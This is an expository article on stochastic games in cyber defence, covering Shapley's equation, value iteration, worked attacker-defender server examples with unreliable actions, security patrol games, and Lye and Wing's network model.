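# Stochastic games in cyber defence when actions may fail and the system's state is uncertain

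## What is a stochastic game, and how is it solved?

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of a contest that unfolds in steps. At each step the players choose actions, which combine with the current situation to determine each player's immediate gain or loss and the probability of each possible next situation. Lloyd Shapley (1953) defined the model in *Stochastic Games* and solved a large class of such games. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have adopted the model, and since 2002 security researchers have used it to study an attacker and a defender on a computer network.

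Three terms from network security recur in this work. An exploit is a program or technique that an attacker uses to take advantage of a software flaw, for instance to take control of a machine. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic or activity on machines and raises an alert when it detects something that resembles an attack.

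In a game of network defence, the *state* is the set of facts about the network that affect what happens next, such as which machines the attacker has compromised. The players' *actions* might be to launch an exploit, install a patch, inspect a machine or do nothing. A *payoff* is a number for what a player gains or loses in one step, which can reflect lost service, an analyst's time or the price of stolen data. The *transition probability* is the chance of moving from the current state to a given next state under a given pair of actions, so the model can include exploits that sometimes fail.

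### Games of a single step

The simplest case has one state and one step. Game theorists call it a matrix game, because a table of payoffs describes it completely. Take a single server, which a defender may inspect and an attacker may attack. An inspection costs the defender 1. Catching an attack is worth 3, so an inspection that catches one brings in 2 on balance. An attack that meets no inspection costs the defender 9. Whatever the defender loses the attacker gains, which makes the game *zero-sum*. The defender's payoffs are:

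| | Attacker attacks | Attacker waits |
|---|---|---|
| Defender inspects | 2 | −1 |
| Defender waits | −9 | 0 |

Both players do better with a *mixed strategy*, which gives each action a probability, than with a fixed choice. If the defender always inspects, the attacker can wait and the defender loses 1, but if the defender always waits, the attacker can safely attack. Suppose the defender inspects with probability $p$. The defender's expected payoff is $2p - 9(1-p)$ if the attacker attacks and $-p$ if the attacker waits. The attacker will pick whichever is worse for the defender, so the defender does best by making the two equal, which gives $p = 0.75$ and an expected payoff of −0.75. By the same reasoning, the attacker should attack with probability 1/12, which holds the defender's expected payoff to −0.75.

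The two numbers agree because, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the most that one player can guarantee in a finite zero-sum matrix game always equals the least to which the other can limit them. This number is the *value* of the game. The two strategies also form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a *general-sum* game, where one player's loss need not be the other's gain, Nash equilibria still exist, but there is generally no single number that both players can enforce.

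### Shapley's model and his equation

A stochastic game is a sequence of matrix games. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) describes a model in which, at each stage, both players learn the current state, choose their actions simultaneously, see each other's choices and collect their payoffs. The next state is then drawn at random according to the transition probabilities. This model assumes that both players always know the state, but a real defender often does not.

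An action with a high payoff now may lead to a bad state later, so each player has to weigh immediate payoffs against future ones. The sum of payoffs over an endless game must also be kept finite. This is usually done today with a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a payoff $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. Shapley used stopping probabilities instead. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) describes his model, in which every pair of actions in every state has a positive probability of ending the game. Let $\sigma$ be the smallest of these probabilities and $M$ the largest absolute payoff. The game survives $t$ steps with probability at most $(1-\sigma)^t$, so the expected total cannot exceed $M + (1-\sigma)M + (1-\sigma)^2M + \dots = M/\sigma$.

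Discounting payoffs and stopping the game at random have the same effect on expected payoffs. If the game stops with probability 0.1 after every step, a player collects a payoff due $t$ steps from now only with probability $0.9^t$, which gives it the same expected value as a discount factor of 0.9. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, interpret the discount as either the players' impatience or the chance that play stops. For a network, stopping is often the more natural interpretation, since the owner may retire the server or the attacker may lose interest. Shapley's version is somewhat more general, because his stopping probabilities can vary with the state and the players' actions.

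Write $v(s)$ for the value of the game that starts in state $s$. Shapley's equation, in the discounted form, is

$$v(s) = \operatorname{val}_{a,b}\Big[\, r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, v(s') \Big].$$

Here $a$ is the defender's action, $b$ is the attacker's, $r(s,a,b)$ is the defender's immediate payoff, and $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The operator "val" gives the value of the matrix game whose entry for each pair of actions is the bracketed expression. Each state's value is therefore the value of a one-step game in which the defender receives the immediate payoff plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

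The unknown values appear on both sides of the equation, which makes them difficult to solve for. Shapley's method for doing so is now called *value iteration*. It starts with any guess for the values, puts that guess into the right-hand side, and solves the resulting matrix game for each state. The answers become the new guess, and the process repeats.

The guesses converge because each round brings any two different guesses closer together. If every entry of a matrix game changes by at most some amount, the value of the game changes by at most the same amount, because a player can keep the old strategy and lose no more than that. If two guesses differ by at most $D$ in any state, the entries of the corresponding matrix games differ by at most $\gamma D$, because they contain the guesses multiplied by $\gamma$ and averaged over next states. The new values therefore also differ by at most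 $\gamma D$. A map that shrinks differences by a fixed factor in this way is called a contraction. A contraction of this kind has exactly one fixed point, which repeated application approaches from any starting guess. There can't be two fixed points, because a round would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. At a discount factor of 0.9, about 22 rounds cut the error to a tenth.

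A player could let each choice depend on everything that has happened so far, whereas a *stationary strategy* gives each action a probability that depends only on the current state. Shapley also proved that both players have optimal stationary strategies, so neither can guarantee a better result by using the history of play. To prove this for the defender, suppose that in every state the defender plays an optimal mix for that state's matrix game, with the true values in its entries. Suppose first that the game stops after $t$ steps and that the defender then receives the value of the state reached. Working backwards from the last step shows that the defender secures at least $v(s)$ against any attacker, including one who remembers all earlier play. The real game has no such final payment and continues after step $t$, but the discounted values of that payment and of everything after step $t$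 are each at most a constant times $\gamma^t$, which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. The defender therefore secures at least $v(s)$ in the real game too, and the same argument applies to the attacker with the roles reversed.

This conclusion depends on the discounting. Farina (2024) points out in *Markov (aka stochastic) games* that in a game with a fixed last step, the best choice usually depends on how much time is left. When the game never ends and the players care only about their long-run average payoff, a player may need to remember past play. The standard example is the Big Match, which Renault analyses. At each step player 2 chooses left or right, and player 1 either keeps playing or freezes the game. While play continues, player 1 earns 1 whenever player 2 chooses right and 0 otherwise. Freezing the game fixes player 1's payoff for ever, at 1 if player 2 chose left at that step and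 at 0 if player 2 chose right. With any discounting the value is 1/2 and stationary strategies achieve it. Without discounting, no stationary strategy guarantees player 1 anything above zero over every sufficiently long run of play. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that player 1 can still come as close to 1/2 as desired by counting the opponent's past choices and freezing the game more readily when left has been common.

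### The server over many steps

The game can now last longer than one step. The server has two states, healthy and breached, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the healthy state, the defender inspects or waits and the attacker attacks or waits, as before. If the defender catches an attack, the server stays healthy and the attacker may try again. If an attack goes uncaught, the server becomes breached, and in the next step the defender loses 10 and the game ends. The breached state therefore has a value of −10. Discounted by one step, this is $0.9 \times (-10) = -9$, which is the source of the 9 in the one-step table.

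Let $v$ be the value of the healthy state to the defender. Shapley's equation makes $v$ the value of this matrix game:

| | Attacker attacks | Attacker waits |
|---|---|---|
| Defender inspects | 2 + 0.9*v* | −1 + 0.9*v* |
| Defender waits | −9 | 0.9*v* |

Suppose the attacker attacks with probability $q$. An inspecting defender expects $3q - 1 + 0.9v$, and a waiting defender expects $-9q + (1-q)\,0.9v$. The attacker makes these equal by choosing $q = 1/(12 + 0.9v)$. Since $v$ must equal what the defender expects from inspecting,

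$$v = 0.9v - 1 + \frac{3}{12 + 0.9v}.$$

Multiplying out gives $0.9v^2 + 21v + 90 = 0$, whose roots are $(-21 \pm \sqrt{117})/1.8$, or about −5.66 and −17.68. A defender who never inspects loses at most 9, so −17.68 cannot be the value. The game is worth −5.66 to the defender and 5.66 to the attacker. Then $0.9v$ is about −5.09, and the attack probability is $q = 1/6.91 \approx 0.14$. The defender must choose the inspection probability $p$ that makes the attacker indifferent between attacking and waiting. This requires $3p = (1-p)(9 + 0.9v)$, so $p = 3.91/6.91 \approx 0.57$.

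The mix reduces the defender's loss to 5.66, less than under either fixed policy. A defender who always inspects loses 1 at every step, a discounted total of 10, while one who never inspects loses 9 to an immediate attack.

Value iteration reaches the same answer without any algebra. Starting from a guess of zero, the first three values are −0.75, −1.41 and −1.99, and the value reaches −4.41 after ten rounds, −5.42 after twenty and −5.61 after thirty. The value after a given number of rounds is also the value of a game with that many steps left, so the iteration shows how the end of the game affects behaviour. The defender inspects with probability 0.75 when one step is left, 0.64 when ten are left, and 0.57 in the endless game. The defender inspects less when more steps remain because even a healthy server faces future inspections and attacks, which the defender counts as a loss of about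 5 in the endless game. A breach there therefore makes the defender worse off by about 4 instead of the full 9.

The square root in the solution is typical. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) notes that the value of a Shapley game is in general irrational, even when every number in the game's description is rational. Solving most games therefore means computing the value to a chosen accuracy.

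### When only one player chooses

If the attacker's behaviour is fixed, or if there is no attacker, only chance, the game reduces to a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of one decision-maker in a changing environment. Shapley's equation still applies, but a maximum over the one player's actions replaces the value of a matrix game. Renault shows that this player always has an optimal stationary strategy that picks a single action in each state, so randomising no longer helps.

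Suppose the defender knows that the attacker attacks the healthy server with a fixed probability of 0.05 at every step. The defender should then never inspect, because the expected loss is 3.10 with no inspection and 8.50 with constant inspection. If the attack probability is 0.3, the defender should always inspect, because the expected loss is 1.00 with constant inspection and 7.30 with none. The better policy in each case is a *best response*, the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. But a defender who stops inspecting because past attacks were rare is exposed to a loss of 9 as soon as an attacker notices. The mixed strategy does less well against a careless attacker, but it limits the expected loss against every attacker.

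### When the players' interests are not opposed

The zero-sum assumption is doubtful in security because few real attackers benefit from what a defender spends on inspections. In the solution to the server example above, the attacker is indifferent between attacking and waiting, so an attacker who never attacked would still "gain" 5.66, which is the discounted total of the defender's inspection costs, $0.566/(1-0.9)$.

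Suppose instead that the attacker gains 10 in the step after an uncaught attack, loses 3 when caught, and gains nothing from the cost of inspections. Waiting forever now earns the attacker zero, so in equilibrium attacking must also earn zero: $-3p + 9(1-p) = 0$, which gives $p = 0.75$. The defender's payoffs, which determine the attack probability, have not changed, so the attacker still attacks with probability 0.14 and the defender still loses 5.66. But the inspection rate rises from 0.57 to 0.75. The equilibrium inspection rate therefore depends on the attacker's payoffs, which the defender can only estimate.

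In 1964, A. M. Fink and M. Takahashi separately proved that every discounted stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions, including general-sum games, has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies. Farina's version of the proof starts from arbitrary stationary strategies and calculates, for each player, state and action, how much the player would gain by taking that action once and then returning to the original strategy. It then shifts some probability towards the actions that offer a gain. Because this adjustment is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of strategies unchanged. Under those strategies, no player can gain by taking a different action once. When the opponents' strategies are fixed, each player faces a Markov decision process, in which a strategy that no such change can improve is optimal, so these strategies form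 a Nash equilibrium.

In a zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and any optimal strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other. Neither property is guaranteed in a general-sum game. For example, suppose two firms share a network and benefit from patching only if they both do it on the same night. There is an equilibrium for each night of the week, but if the firms prepare for different nights, both do worse than if they had chosen the same one.

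Value iteration can also fail to find a stationary equilibrium. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, describe a small example by Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman in which two players each control one state and have two actions there, and the only stationary equilibrium is mixed. This equilibrium consists of the probabilities with which each player must choose between the two actions to keep the other player indifferent. These probabilities cannot be computed from the values of the next states, from which one can tell at most that the two actions are equally good for the player choosing.

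No fast general method has replaced it. In *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that it is PPAD-complete to find an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies that holds from every starting state. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but have no known polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input size. "Complete" means that a fast algorithm for this one problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player matrix game is already PPAD-complete, so by this measure adding states and time doesn't make the simultaneous-move problem harder. In turn-taking games, where only one player moves in each state, the one-step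 problem is trivial, but Hansen and Nie, building on a hardness proof by Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, showed that finding a stationary equilibrium of the whole two-player game is also PPAD-complete.

Zero-sum games look easier. Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues (2024), in *Monotone Contractions*, showed that approximating Shapley's values is in UEOPL, a class narrower than PPAD for problems with a single solution. Attia and Oliu-Barton reported in 2019 that every known algorithm for computing the value took exponential time in the worst case. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*, have since shown how to approximate the values of a discounted game in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. It is not yet known whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

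Value iteration is hardest when the discount factor is extremely close to 1, because the number of rounds grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.9, about 130 rounds reduce any initial error a millionfold. For a defender with a discount factor like that, the number of states adds more to the computation than the number of rounds, because every round requires solving a matrix game for each state.

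## How does the model represent an action that may fail?

In the server example, an inspection always caught an attack, and an uncaught attack always breached the server. In practice, exploits sometimes crash, patches arrive late and analysts overlook things. A stochastic game can represent these failures because it moves from one state to the next according to probabilities.

Suppose that in state $s$ the defender chooses $a$, the attacker chooses $b$, and chance then picks an outcome $\omega$, such as "the exploit works" or "the exploit crashes", with probability $\rho(\omega \mid s,a,b)$. Each outcome leads to a definite next state $g(s,a,b,\omega)$ and brings the defender a definite payoff $u(s,a,b,\omega)$. The transition probabilities and payoffs of the game are then

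$$P(s' \mid s,a,b) = \sum_{\omega:\; g(s,a,b,\omega)=s'} \rho(\omega \mid s,a,b), \qquad r(s,a,b) = \sum_{\omega} \rho(\omega \mid s,a,b)\, u(s,a,b,\omega).$$

The left-hand sum adds the probabilities of all outcomes that lead to the same next state, and the right-hand sum averages the payoffs. The result is an ordinary stochastic game that no longer includes the individual outcomes.

### Failures, delays, blocked actions and mistakes

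An action that fails leaves the state unchanged, although the attempt may still reduce the player's payoff. *Markov Game Modeling of Moving Target Defense for Strategic Detection of Threats* (2018) gives a typical example. An attacker may try to exploit a flaw in a server that holds a cloud network's user accounts, and the defender may or may not be monitoring that server. If the defender is not monitoring it, the exploit succeeds with probability 0.5 and the game stays in the same state with probability 0.5.

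Defensive actions can also fail. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (2022) gives the example of a defender who tries to install a patch that the vendor has not yet released. If the modeller knows how often this happens, that frequency becomes the probability of high damage despite the attempt to patch. The paper distinguishes this failure from a defender's decision not to patch when the strategy calls for it. The equilibrium calculation already accounts for the failure, whereas choosing not to patch departs from the equilibrium and leaves the network less protected.

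The chance of success can also depend on the state. In *Towards High-Resolution Multi-Stage Security Games*, Laszka, Koutsoukos and Vorobeychik (2019) assume that an attack is more likely to succeed when the attacker already controls more machines, because machines on a network tend to trust their neighbours and one failure can cause others. The state must therefore record which machines the attacker controls.

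A delayed action needs extra states. If a repair takes two steps, the game can pass through a "repair under way, one step to go" state, from which it moves on with certainty. If the length of the delay is random, a single waiting state is enough. An intrusion that completes with probability 0.2 at each step, and otherwise stays in the waiting state, takes five steps on average. The players can act while they wait, so a delay may have effects beyond the lost time.

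Sometimes an action would have worked had the other player done something else at the same moment. For this the transition probability has to depend on both actions together, as it does in Shapley's model. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, describe a network of $N$ servers whose state is the number that the attacker has compromised. An attack adds one to that number with probability $p_A$ and otherwise changes nothing. If the defender orders a recovery, the number returns to zero with certainty, even if the attacker is attacking in the same step. So a perfectly good exploit achieves nothing when it coincides with a recovery. (The defender in their game sees only alerts, but this does not affect the transition rule.)

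Some models give the defence a probability of blocking an attack. *Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic Games* (2019) models a wireless sensor network in which the attacker chooses how fast to attack and the defender how fast to scan. The probability of a successful defence is 0.16 times the detection rate times the ratio of scan rate to attack rate, capped at 1. With a detection rate of 1, a defender who scans three times as fast as the attacker attacks succeeds with probability 0.48, and doubling the attack rate halves that. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (2019) calculates the attacker's probability of advancing by multiplying the chance that a move would succeed without a defender, the chance that the defence does not filter it out and the chance that the defence does not capture it for study. If these were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, the attacker would advance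 with probability 0.225. Separating the factors is useful because a better exploit changes only the first and a better filter only the second.

A player may also carry out the wrong action, as when a nervous chess player makes an unintended move. Game theorists call this a trembling hand. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning*, distinguish it from an action that the player performs correctly but whose effect is uncertain. They attach to each intended action a probability for every action that might take its place. A robot that means to move one block might do so with probability 0.9 and make one of two wrong moves with probabilities 0.04 and 0.06. If $e(a' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of doing $a'$ when intending $a$, the intended action has the transition probabilities

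$$\tilde P(s' \mid s,a,b) = \sum_{a'} e(a' \mid s,a)\, P(s' \mid s,a',b),$$

and the same average applies to its payoffs. When the rest of the world is predictable, Yu and colleagues solve the result as a Markov decision process. In a game both players can tremble, and the modeller averages over both errors.

The mathematics is the same whether a firewall rule failed because of a software bug or because an administrator typed the wrong address. The cause does matter for estimating or reducing the probability of failure, since better software will not prevent typing errors. The two kinds of failure also tend to have different costs for the defender, which can change the result, as the server example will show.

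### Why random effects need no new theory

Shapley's equation already averages the value of the next state over the transition probabilities. Value iteration converges for any transition probabilities, not only 0 and 1, and both players still have optimal stationary strategies. A player who finds that an exploit has failed looks at the current state and plays the mix of actions their strategy gives for it, so they need no separate contingency plan.

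This holds only if both players learn the resulting state before they act again. In *Stochastic games have a value*, Mertens and Neyman define the game so that both players observe the current state at each stage before choosing an action. Raghavan adds in a survey of these games that both players know the transition probabilities. The players must therefore know an exploit's probability of success in advance, but they need not know whether it will succeed.

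The state must also contain everything that affects the odds of success. If an exploit succeeds half the time and each attempt is independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed with probability 31/32, or about 97 per cent. But the one-half figure might instead mean that half of all servers run a vulnerable version of the software. In that case, repeated attempts on the same server all give the same result, so five are no better than one. To represent this correctly, the modeller has to include in the state whether the server is vulnerable, and it is quite possible that neither player can observe this.

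The model also assumes that the players care only about their average payoff. A certain loss of 4.5 and an even chance of losing 9 or nothing are equivalent in Shapley's equation. An organisation that could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one would need payoffs in which the larger loss counts for more than its cost in money.

### The server with unreliable actions

Return to the server and suppose that an uncaught attack succeeds only half the time. When it fails, the server stays healthy. Only one entry in the table changes:

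| | Attacker attacks | Attacker waits |
|---|---|---|
| Defender inspects | 2 + 0.9*v* | −1 + 0.9*v* |
| Defender waits | −4.5 + 0.45*v* | 0.9*v* |

The new entry is half of −9, for the breach, plus half of $0.9v$, for the server that stays healthy.

Let the defender inspect with probability $p$. If the attacker waits, the defender expects $-p + 0.9v$, and since this must equal $v$, it follows that $v = -10p$. The inspection probability must also leave the attacker indifferent between waiting and attacking, which requires $3p = (1-p)(4.5 + 0.45v)$. Substituting $v = -10p$ gives

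$$3p = 4.5\,(1-p)^2,$$

whose solution between 0 and 1 is $p \approx 0.45$. The defender's loss is therefore 4.51, compared with 5.66 when attacks always succeed. Halving the success rate of attacks has cut the loss by only a fifth.

The relation $v = -10p$ helps to explain why. A defender who kept inspecting at the old rate of 0.57 could still lose 5.66, because the attacker could stop attacking and let the losses from inspecting accumulate. The defender can guarantee a smaller loss only by inspecting less, which makes attacks more attractive.

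The attacker attacks more often when attacks can fail. In equilibrium, the expected benefit of an inspection equals its cost of 1, so the probability of an attack is 1 divided by the benefit of inspecting when an attack occurs. With reliable attacks, catching one earned the defender 3 and averted a loss of 3.91, so the benefit was 6.91 and the attack probability was 1/6.91, or 0.14. Now an attack succeeds only half the time, and a breach leaves the defender worse off by $9 - 0.9 \times 4.51 = 4.94$, so an inspection averts an expected loss of 2.47. The benefit falls to 3 + 2.47 = 5.47, and the attack probability rises to 0.18.

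Suppose inspections can fail too, each missing a fifth of attacks, and that a missed attack still succeeds half the time. When an inspection coincides with an attack, the defender loses 1, gains 3 with probability 0.8, and suffers a breach with probability $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. The top left entry becomes $-1 + 2.4 - 0.9 + 0.81v = 0.5 + 0.81v$. Solving as before gives $3.6p^2 - 10.5p + 4.5 = 0$ and $p \approx 0.52$, so the loss is 5.22. Inspecting during an attack now gains the defender only 2.4 from catches and 1.72 from averted harm, a total of 4.12, so the attack probability is 1/4.12, or 0.24.

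| | Defender's loss | Inspection probability | Attack probability | Chance of breach per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action works | 5.66 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 6.3% |
| Half of uncaught attacks fail | 4.51 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 5.0% |
| Inspections also miss a fifth of attacks | 5.22 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 7.1% |

The last column is the chance that a healthy server is breached in the current step. It is higher in the bottom row than in the top row, although the defender's loss is lower. The attacker tries so much more often that the defender also catches more attacks, and after counting the 3 for each catch, the net loss from inspections is 0.22 a step instead of 0.32. The value of the game is therefore a poor guide to how often the server will be breached, and an owner who cared mainly about breaches would want payoffs that give them more weight.

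The loss also rises with the success rate of uncaught attacks, but more slowly at higher rates. With perfect inspections, it is 1.95 at a success rate of 0.1, 3.33 at 0.25, 4.51 at 0.5, 5.20 at 0.75, and 5.66 at 1. Cutting the rate from 1 to 0.5 therefore reduces the loss by 1.14, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces it by 2.57. In simulations of a larger game, *A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies* (2025) varied the success rate of one exploit at a time, holding the other five fixed, and averaged the payoffs over 1,000 runs. The defender's payoff fell as the success rate rose, but more slowly in networks with more machines. The paper takes this as a sign that larger networks are more resilient, but it may also mean that a single exploit matters less when there is more to attack.

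Laszka and colleagues model hardening, which makes software harder to break into, as either a lower chance that an attack succeeds or a higher cost of launching one. The two have different effects in the general-sum version of the server game, where the attacker gains 10 in the step after a breach and loses 3 when caught. Halving the success rate reduces the inspection rate from 0.75 to 0.60 and the defender's loss from 5.66 to 4.51. If hardening instead makes each attack cost the attacker 1, the inspection rate falls to 0.67 but the loss stays at 5.66. The attacker attacks as often as before because the attack probability depends on the defender's payoffs, which have not changed. The attacker gives up only when an attack costs more than 9, the discounted value of a breach that is sure to succeed.

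A delay between infection and breach can help the defender considerably. Suppose that attacks always succeed if uncaught, but that a successful attack first infects the server and breaches it one step later. If nobody can act in the meantime, the delay only discounts the harm once more, and the defender's loss falls from 5.66 to 5.28. If the defender can see the infection and remove it at a loss of 2, the infected state is worth $-2 + 0.9v$, and the solution is $v = -3.33$. The defender then inspects a third of the time and prevents every breach by removing every infection, which is possible only if it sees each infection in time.

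A mistake in carrying out an inspection does not always increase the defender's loss. Suppose that one planned inspection in ten never takes place because the analyst is busy elsewhere, and that the defender does not incur its cost. The defender can plan to inspect with probability $0.57/0.9 = 0.63$, so that inspections take place with the intended probability of 0.57 and the loss stays at 5.66. If the inspection does take place, at a cost of 1, but misses one attack in ten, the defender cannot correct for the error in this way, and the loss rises to 6.04. Skipped inspections would also increase the loss if the defender wanted to inspect with probability above 0.9, because one planned inspection in ten would still not take place.

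### Patrols that depart from the plan

Researchers have studied execution error closely in another branch of game theory, which deals with police patrols and guards. In a *Stackelberg security game*, the defender commits to a mixed strategy, and the attacker observes it before choosing a target. The basic game has one round and no changing state. The defender's strategy is a set of *coverage probabilities*, one for each target, and the attacker plays a best response to them.

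*Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* (Yin, Jain and colleagues, 2011) starts from the patrols at Los Angeles airport. A dog team scheduled for one terminal may be called urgently to another, and an attacker watching the terminals may mistake a passing officer for a patrol. The paper uses an example with two targets and one guard to show how fragile the usual solution can be. If the attacker strikes the first target, the defender gets 10 if the guard is there and 0 if not. If the attacker strikes the second, the defender gets 0 if the guard is there and −10 if not. At either target, the attacker gains 1 if the guard is absent and loses 1 if the guard is present.

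The usual solution divides the guard's time equally. The attacker is then indifferent between the two targets, and by a common convention breaks the tie in the defender's favour by choosing the first, which gives the defender 5 on average. If coverage of the second target drops even slightly, the attacker prefers that target, and the defender's average falls to −5.

RECON, the remedy Yin and colleagues propose, assumes limits on the size of the errors instead of assigning them probabilities. Actual coverage of each target may differ from planned coverage by at most $\alpha$, and the attacker's estimate may differ from actual coverage by at most $\beta$. RECON finds the plan that does best when both errors are as bad as those limits allow. If the attacker's estimates may be off by up to 0.1 and the guard makes no errors, the best plan covers the first target with a probability just under 0.4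 and the second with just over 0.6. The attacker then always chooses the first, and the defender is guaranteed an expected payoff of almost 4.

An execution error lowers the defender's guaranteed payoff more than an observation error of the same size. The same plan still keeps the attacker on the first target, but actual coverage there may be only 0.3, so the defender is guaranteed a payoff of only 3. Both errors change what the attacker believes, but an execution error also changes how well the target is protected. Jain, Yin and colleagues, in *Addressing Execution and Observation Error in Security Games*, found the same ordering in a game with five targets. The defender's guaranteed payoff was −0.31 without errors, −0.49 with an observation error of up to 0.02, and −0.60 with an execution error of up to 0.02.

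In random games with 80 targets and both errors at 0.1, RECON guaranteed the defender −0.7 on average. A plan that ignored errors guaranteed −8.0, and one designed for attackers who reason imperfectly guaranteed −8.4. Even errors of 0.01 lowered the guarantee of the plan that ignored them from 2.9 to −7.0. These figures measure the worst case, which is what RECON maximises, so it was bound to score best. They show how far an unlucky combination of small errors can lower the defender's payoff, but not how often one would occur.

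In the one-step server game, the defender inspects with probability 0.75 and loses 0.75 on average. If the defender knows only that the true inspection rate lies between 0.65 and 0.85, the worst case is an average loss of 1.85, which occurs when the rate is 0.65 and the attacker is certain to attack. Planning to inspect with probability 0.83 reduces the worst-case loss to 0.93. A defender who knew that the true rate was always exactly 0.1 below the planned rate would plan for 0.85 and lose only 0.75. Planning with limits is safer than planning with probabilities when nobody knows how the errors behave, but it leads to some needless inspections when the errors turn out to be mild.

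Neither version covers what a patrol should do after something goes wrong. *Game-theoretic Randomization for Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Jiang, Yin and colleagues, 2013) addresses this problem for ticket inspectors on the Los Angeles Metro. When the sheriff's department tested computer-generated schedules, arrests, citations and emergencies interrupted many of them. An officer who missed a train because of an arrest had no instructions for the rest of the shift.

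Jiang and colleagues define each patrol's state as its location and the time, and give each move a probability of failing. In their worked example, a patrol trying to move between two locations fails one time in ten and stays where it is. Where several patrols must coordinate and a delay lasts more than one step, they add states in which the delayed patrol can only wait. The solution gives the probability of taking each action in every state a patrol can reach, so it still applies after an officer misses a train.

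Simulations of the method were based on real timetables and passenger counts, with six patrols working three-hour shifts on the Red Line. Each operation could be delayed by ten minutes. As the probability of a delay rose from 0 to 25 per cent, revenue fell by 3.6 per cent under the new, state-dependent strategy. It fell by 37.0 per cent if interrupted officers chose their next actions at random and by 75.4 per cent if they abandoned the schedule, which was common practice. Much of this gap comes from the assumption that every passenger knows the true frequency of checks and dodges the fare as soon as it pays. Real passengers would surely react more slowly. But the benefit of the state-dependent strategy comes from what officers do after a delay, since delays were equally frequent under all three policies.

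### Lye and Wing's network

Lye and Wing (2002), in *Game Strategies in Network Security*, modelled a computer network as a general-sum stochastic game in which actions can fail. The players are an attacker and the network's administrator. The network has three machines behind a router and a firewall: a public web server, a private file server and a private workstation. The attacker starts on the internet and can reach only the web server directly.

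The state of each machine lists the programs running on it, including any malicious ones, and records whether the attacker has compromised a user account and whether data has been stolen or corrupted. There are 63 possible lists of programs, and each of the other two facts is either true or false, so each machine has 252 possible states. The network state also records the traffic on each of four links as one of four levels. This gives $252^3 \times 4^4$, or about 4.1 billion, states. Lye and Wing kept 18 of them, which they picked by hand by following three attacks from beginning to end.

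In one attack, the attacker breaks into the web server, defaces the website and leaves. In another, the attacker floods the internal network with traffic from a compromised web server until nothing works. In the third and most damaging attack, the attacker breaks in through the file-transfer program, installs a *sniffer* to record passwords as they cross the network, and uses a stolen password file to take over the file server or the workstation and copy its data.

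Lye and Wing set the success probabilities by intuition and suggested that case studies, statistics and simulations could supply better ones. Breaking into a program on the web server works with probability 0.5, as does installing the sniffer. Cracking the main password of the file server or workstation works with probability 0.9, and copying the data never fails. If every step had to work the first time, the data theft would succeed with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.225$, but the attacker can try again after a failure. For the administrator, installing a sniffer detector works half the time, and removing a compromised account always works.

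One of these transition probabilities includes a player's behaviour as if it were a property of the network. When the internal flood begins, it gets worse with probability 0.8 even if the attacker does nothing more. The other 0.2 is the assumed chance that the administrator notices and intervenes. Because the model fixes this chance in advance, we cannot use the equilibrium to judge whether the administrator ought to pay closer attention.

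The payoffs are measured in minutes of recovery work. The department's network manager estimated that finding the cause of a crashed service and restarting it would take 10 or 15 minutes. The attacker gains the time the administrator must spend, so breaking into the web server and forcing a restart earns about 10. Defacing the website earns 99. No amount of work can recover stolen financial data, so Lye and Wing chose a reward of 999 for stealing it. For some events, the administrator's loss differs from the attacker's gain, so the game is not zero-sum and value iteration cannot be relied on to solve it.

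They used a nonlinear program instead, a problem of minimising one formula subject to constraints. Its variables are both players' mixed strategies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and a trial value $u_k(s)$ for each player $k$ in each state. The constraints say that no single action, followed by the trial values, may give a player more than the trial value of the current state while the opponent keeps to the chosen strategy. Subject to this, the program minimises

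$$\sum_{k=1}^{2} \sum_{s} \Big[ u_k(s) - r_k(s,\pi_1,\pi_2) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi_1,\pi_2)\, u_k(s') \Big].$$

Each bracket is the gap between a trial value and what the player receives under the strategies. It cannot be negative, because the constraints hold for every action and therefore for any mix of actions. If all the gaps are zero, each player receives the full trial value and no action would bring more, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every equilibrium in stationary strategies makes the gaps zero. Because the formula multiplies the unknown strategies by each other and by the unknown values, a solver can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but is not an equilibrium. A total above zero would reveal this. With 18 states and three actions per player in each, the calculation took about 45 minutes on a 600-megahertz computer.

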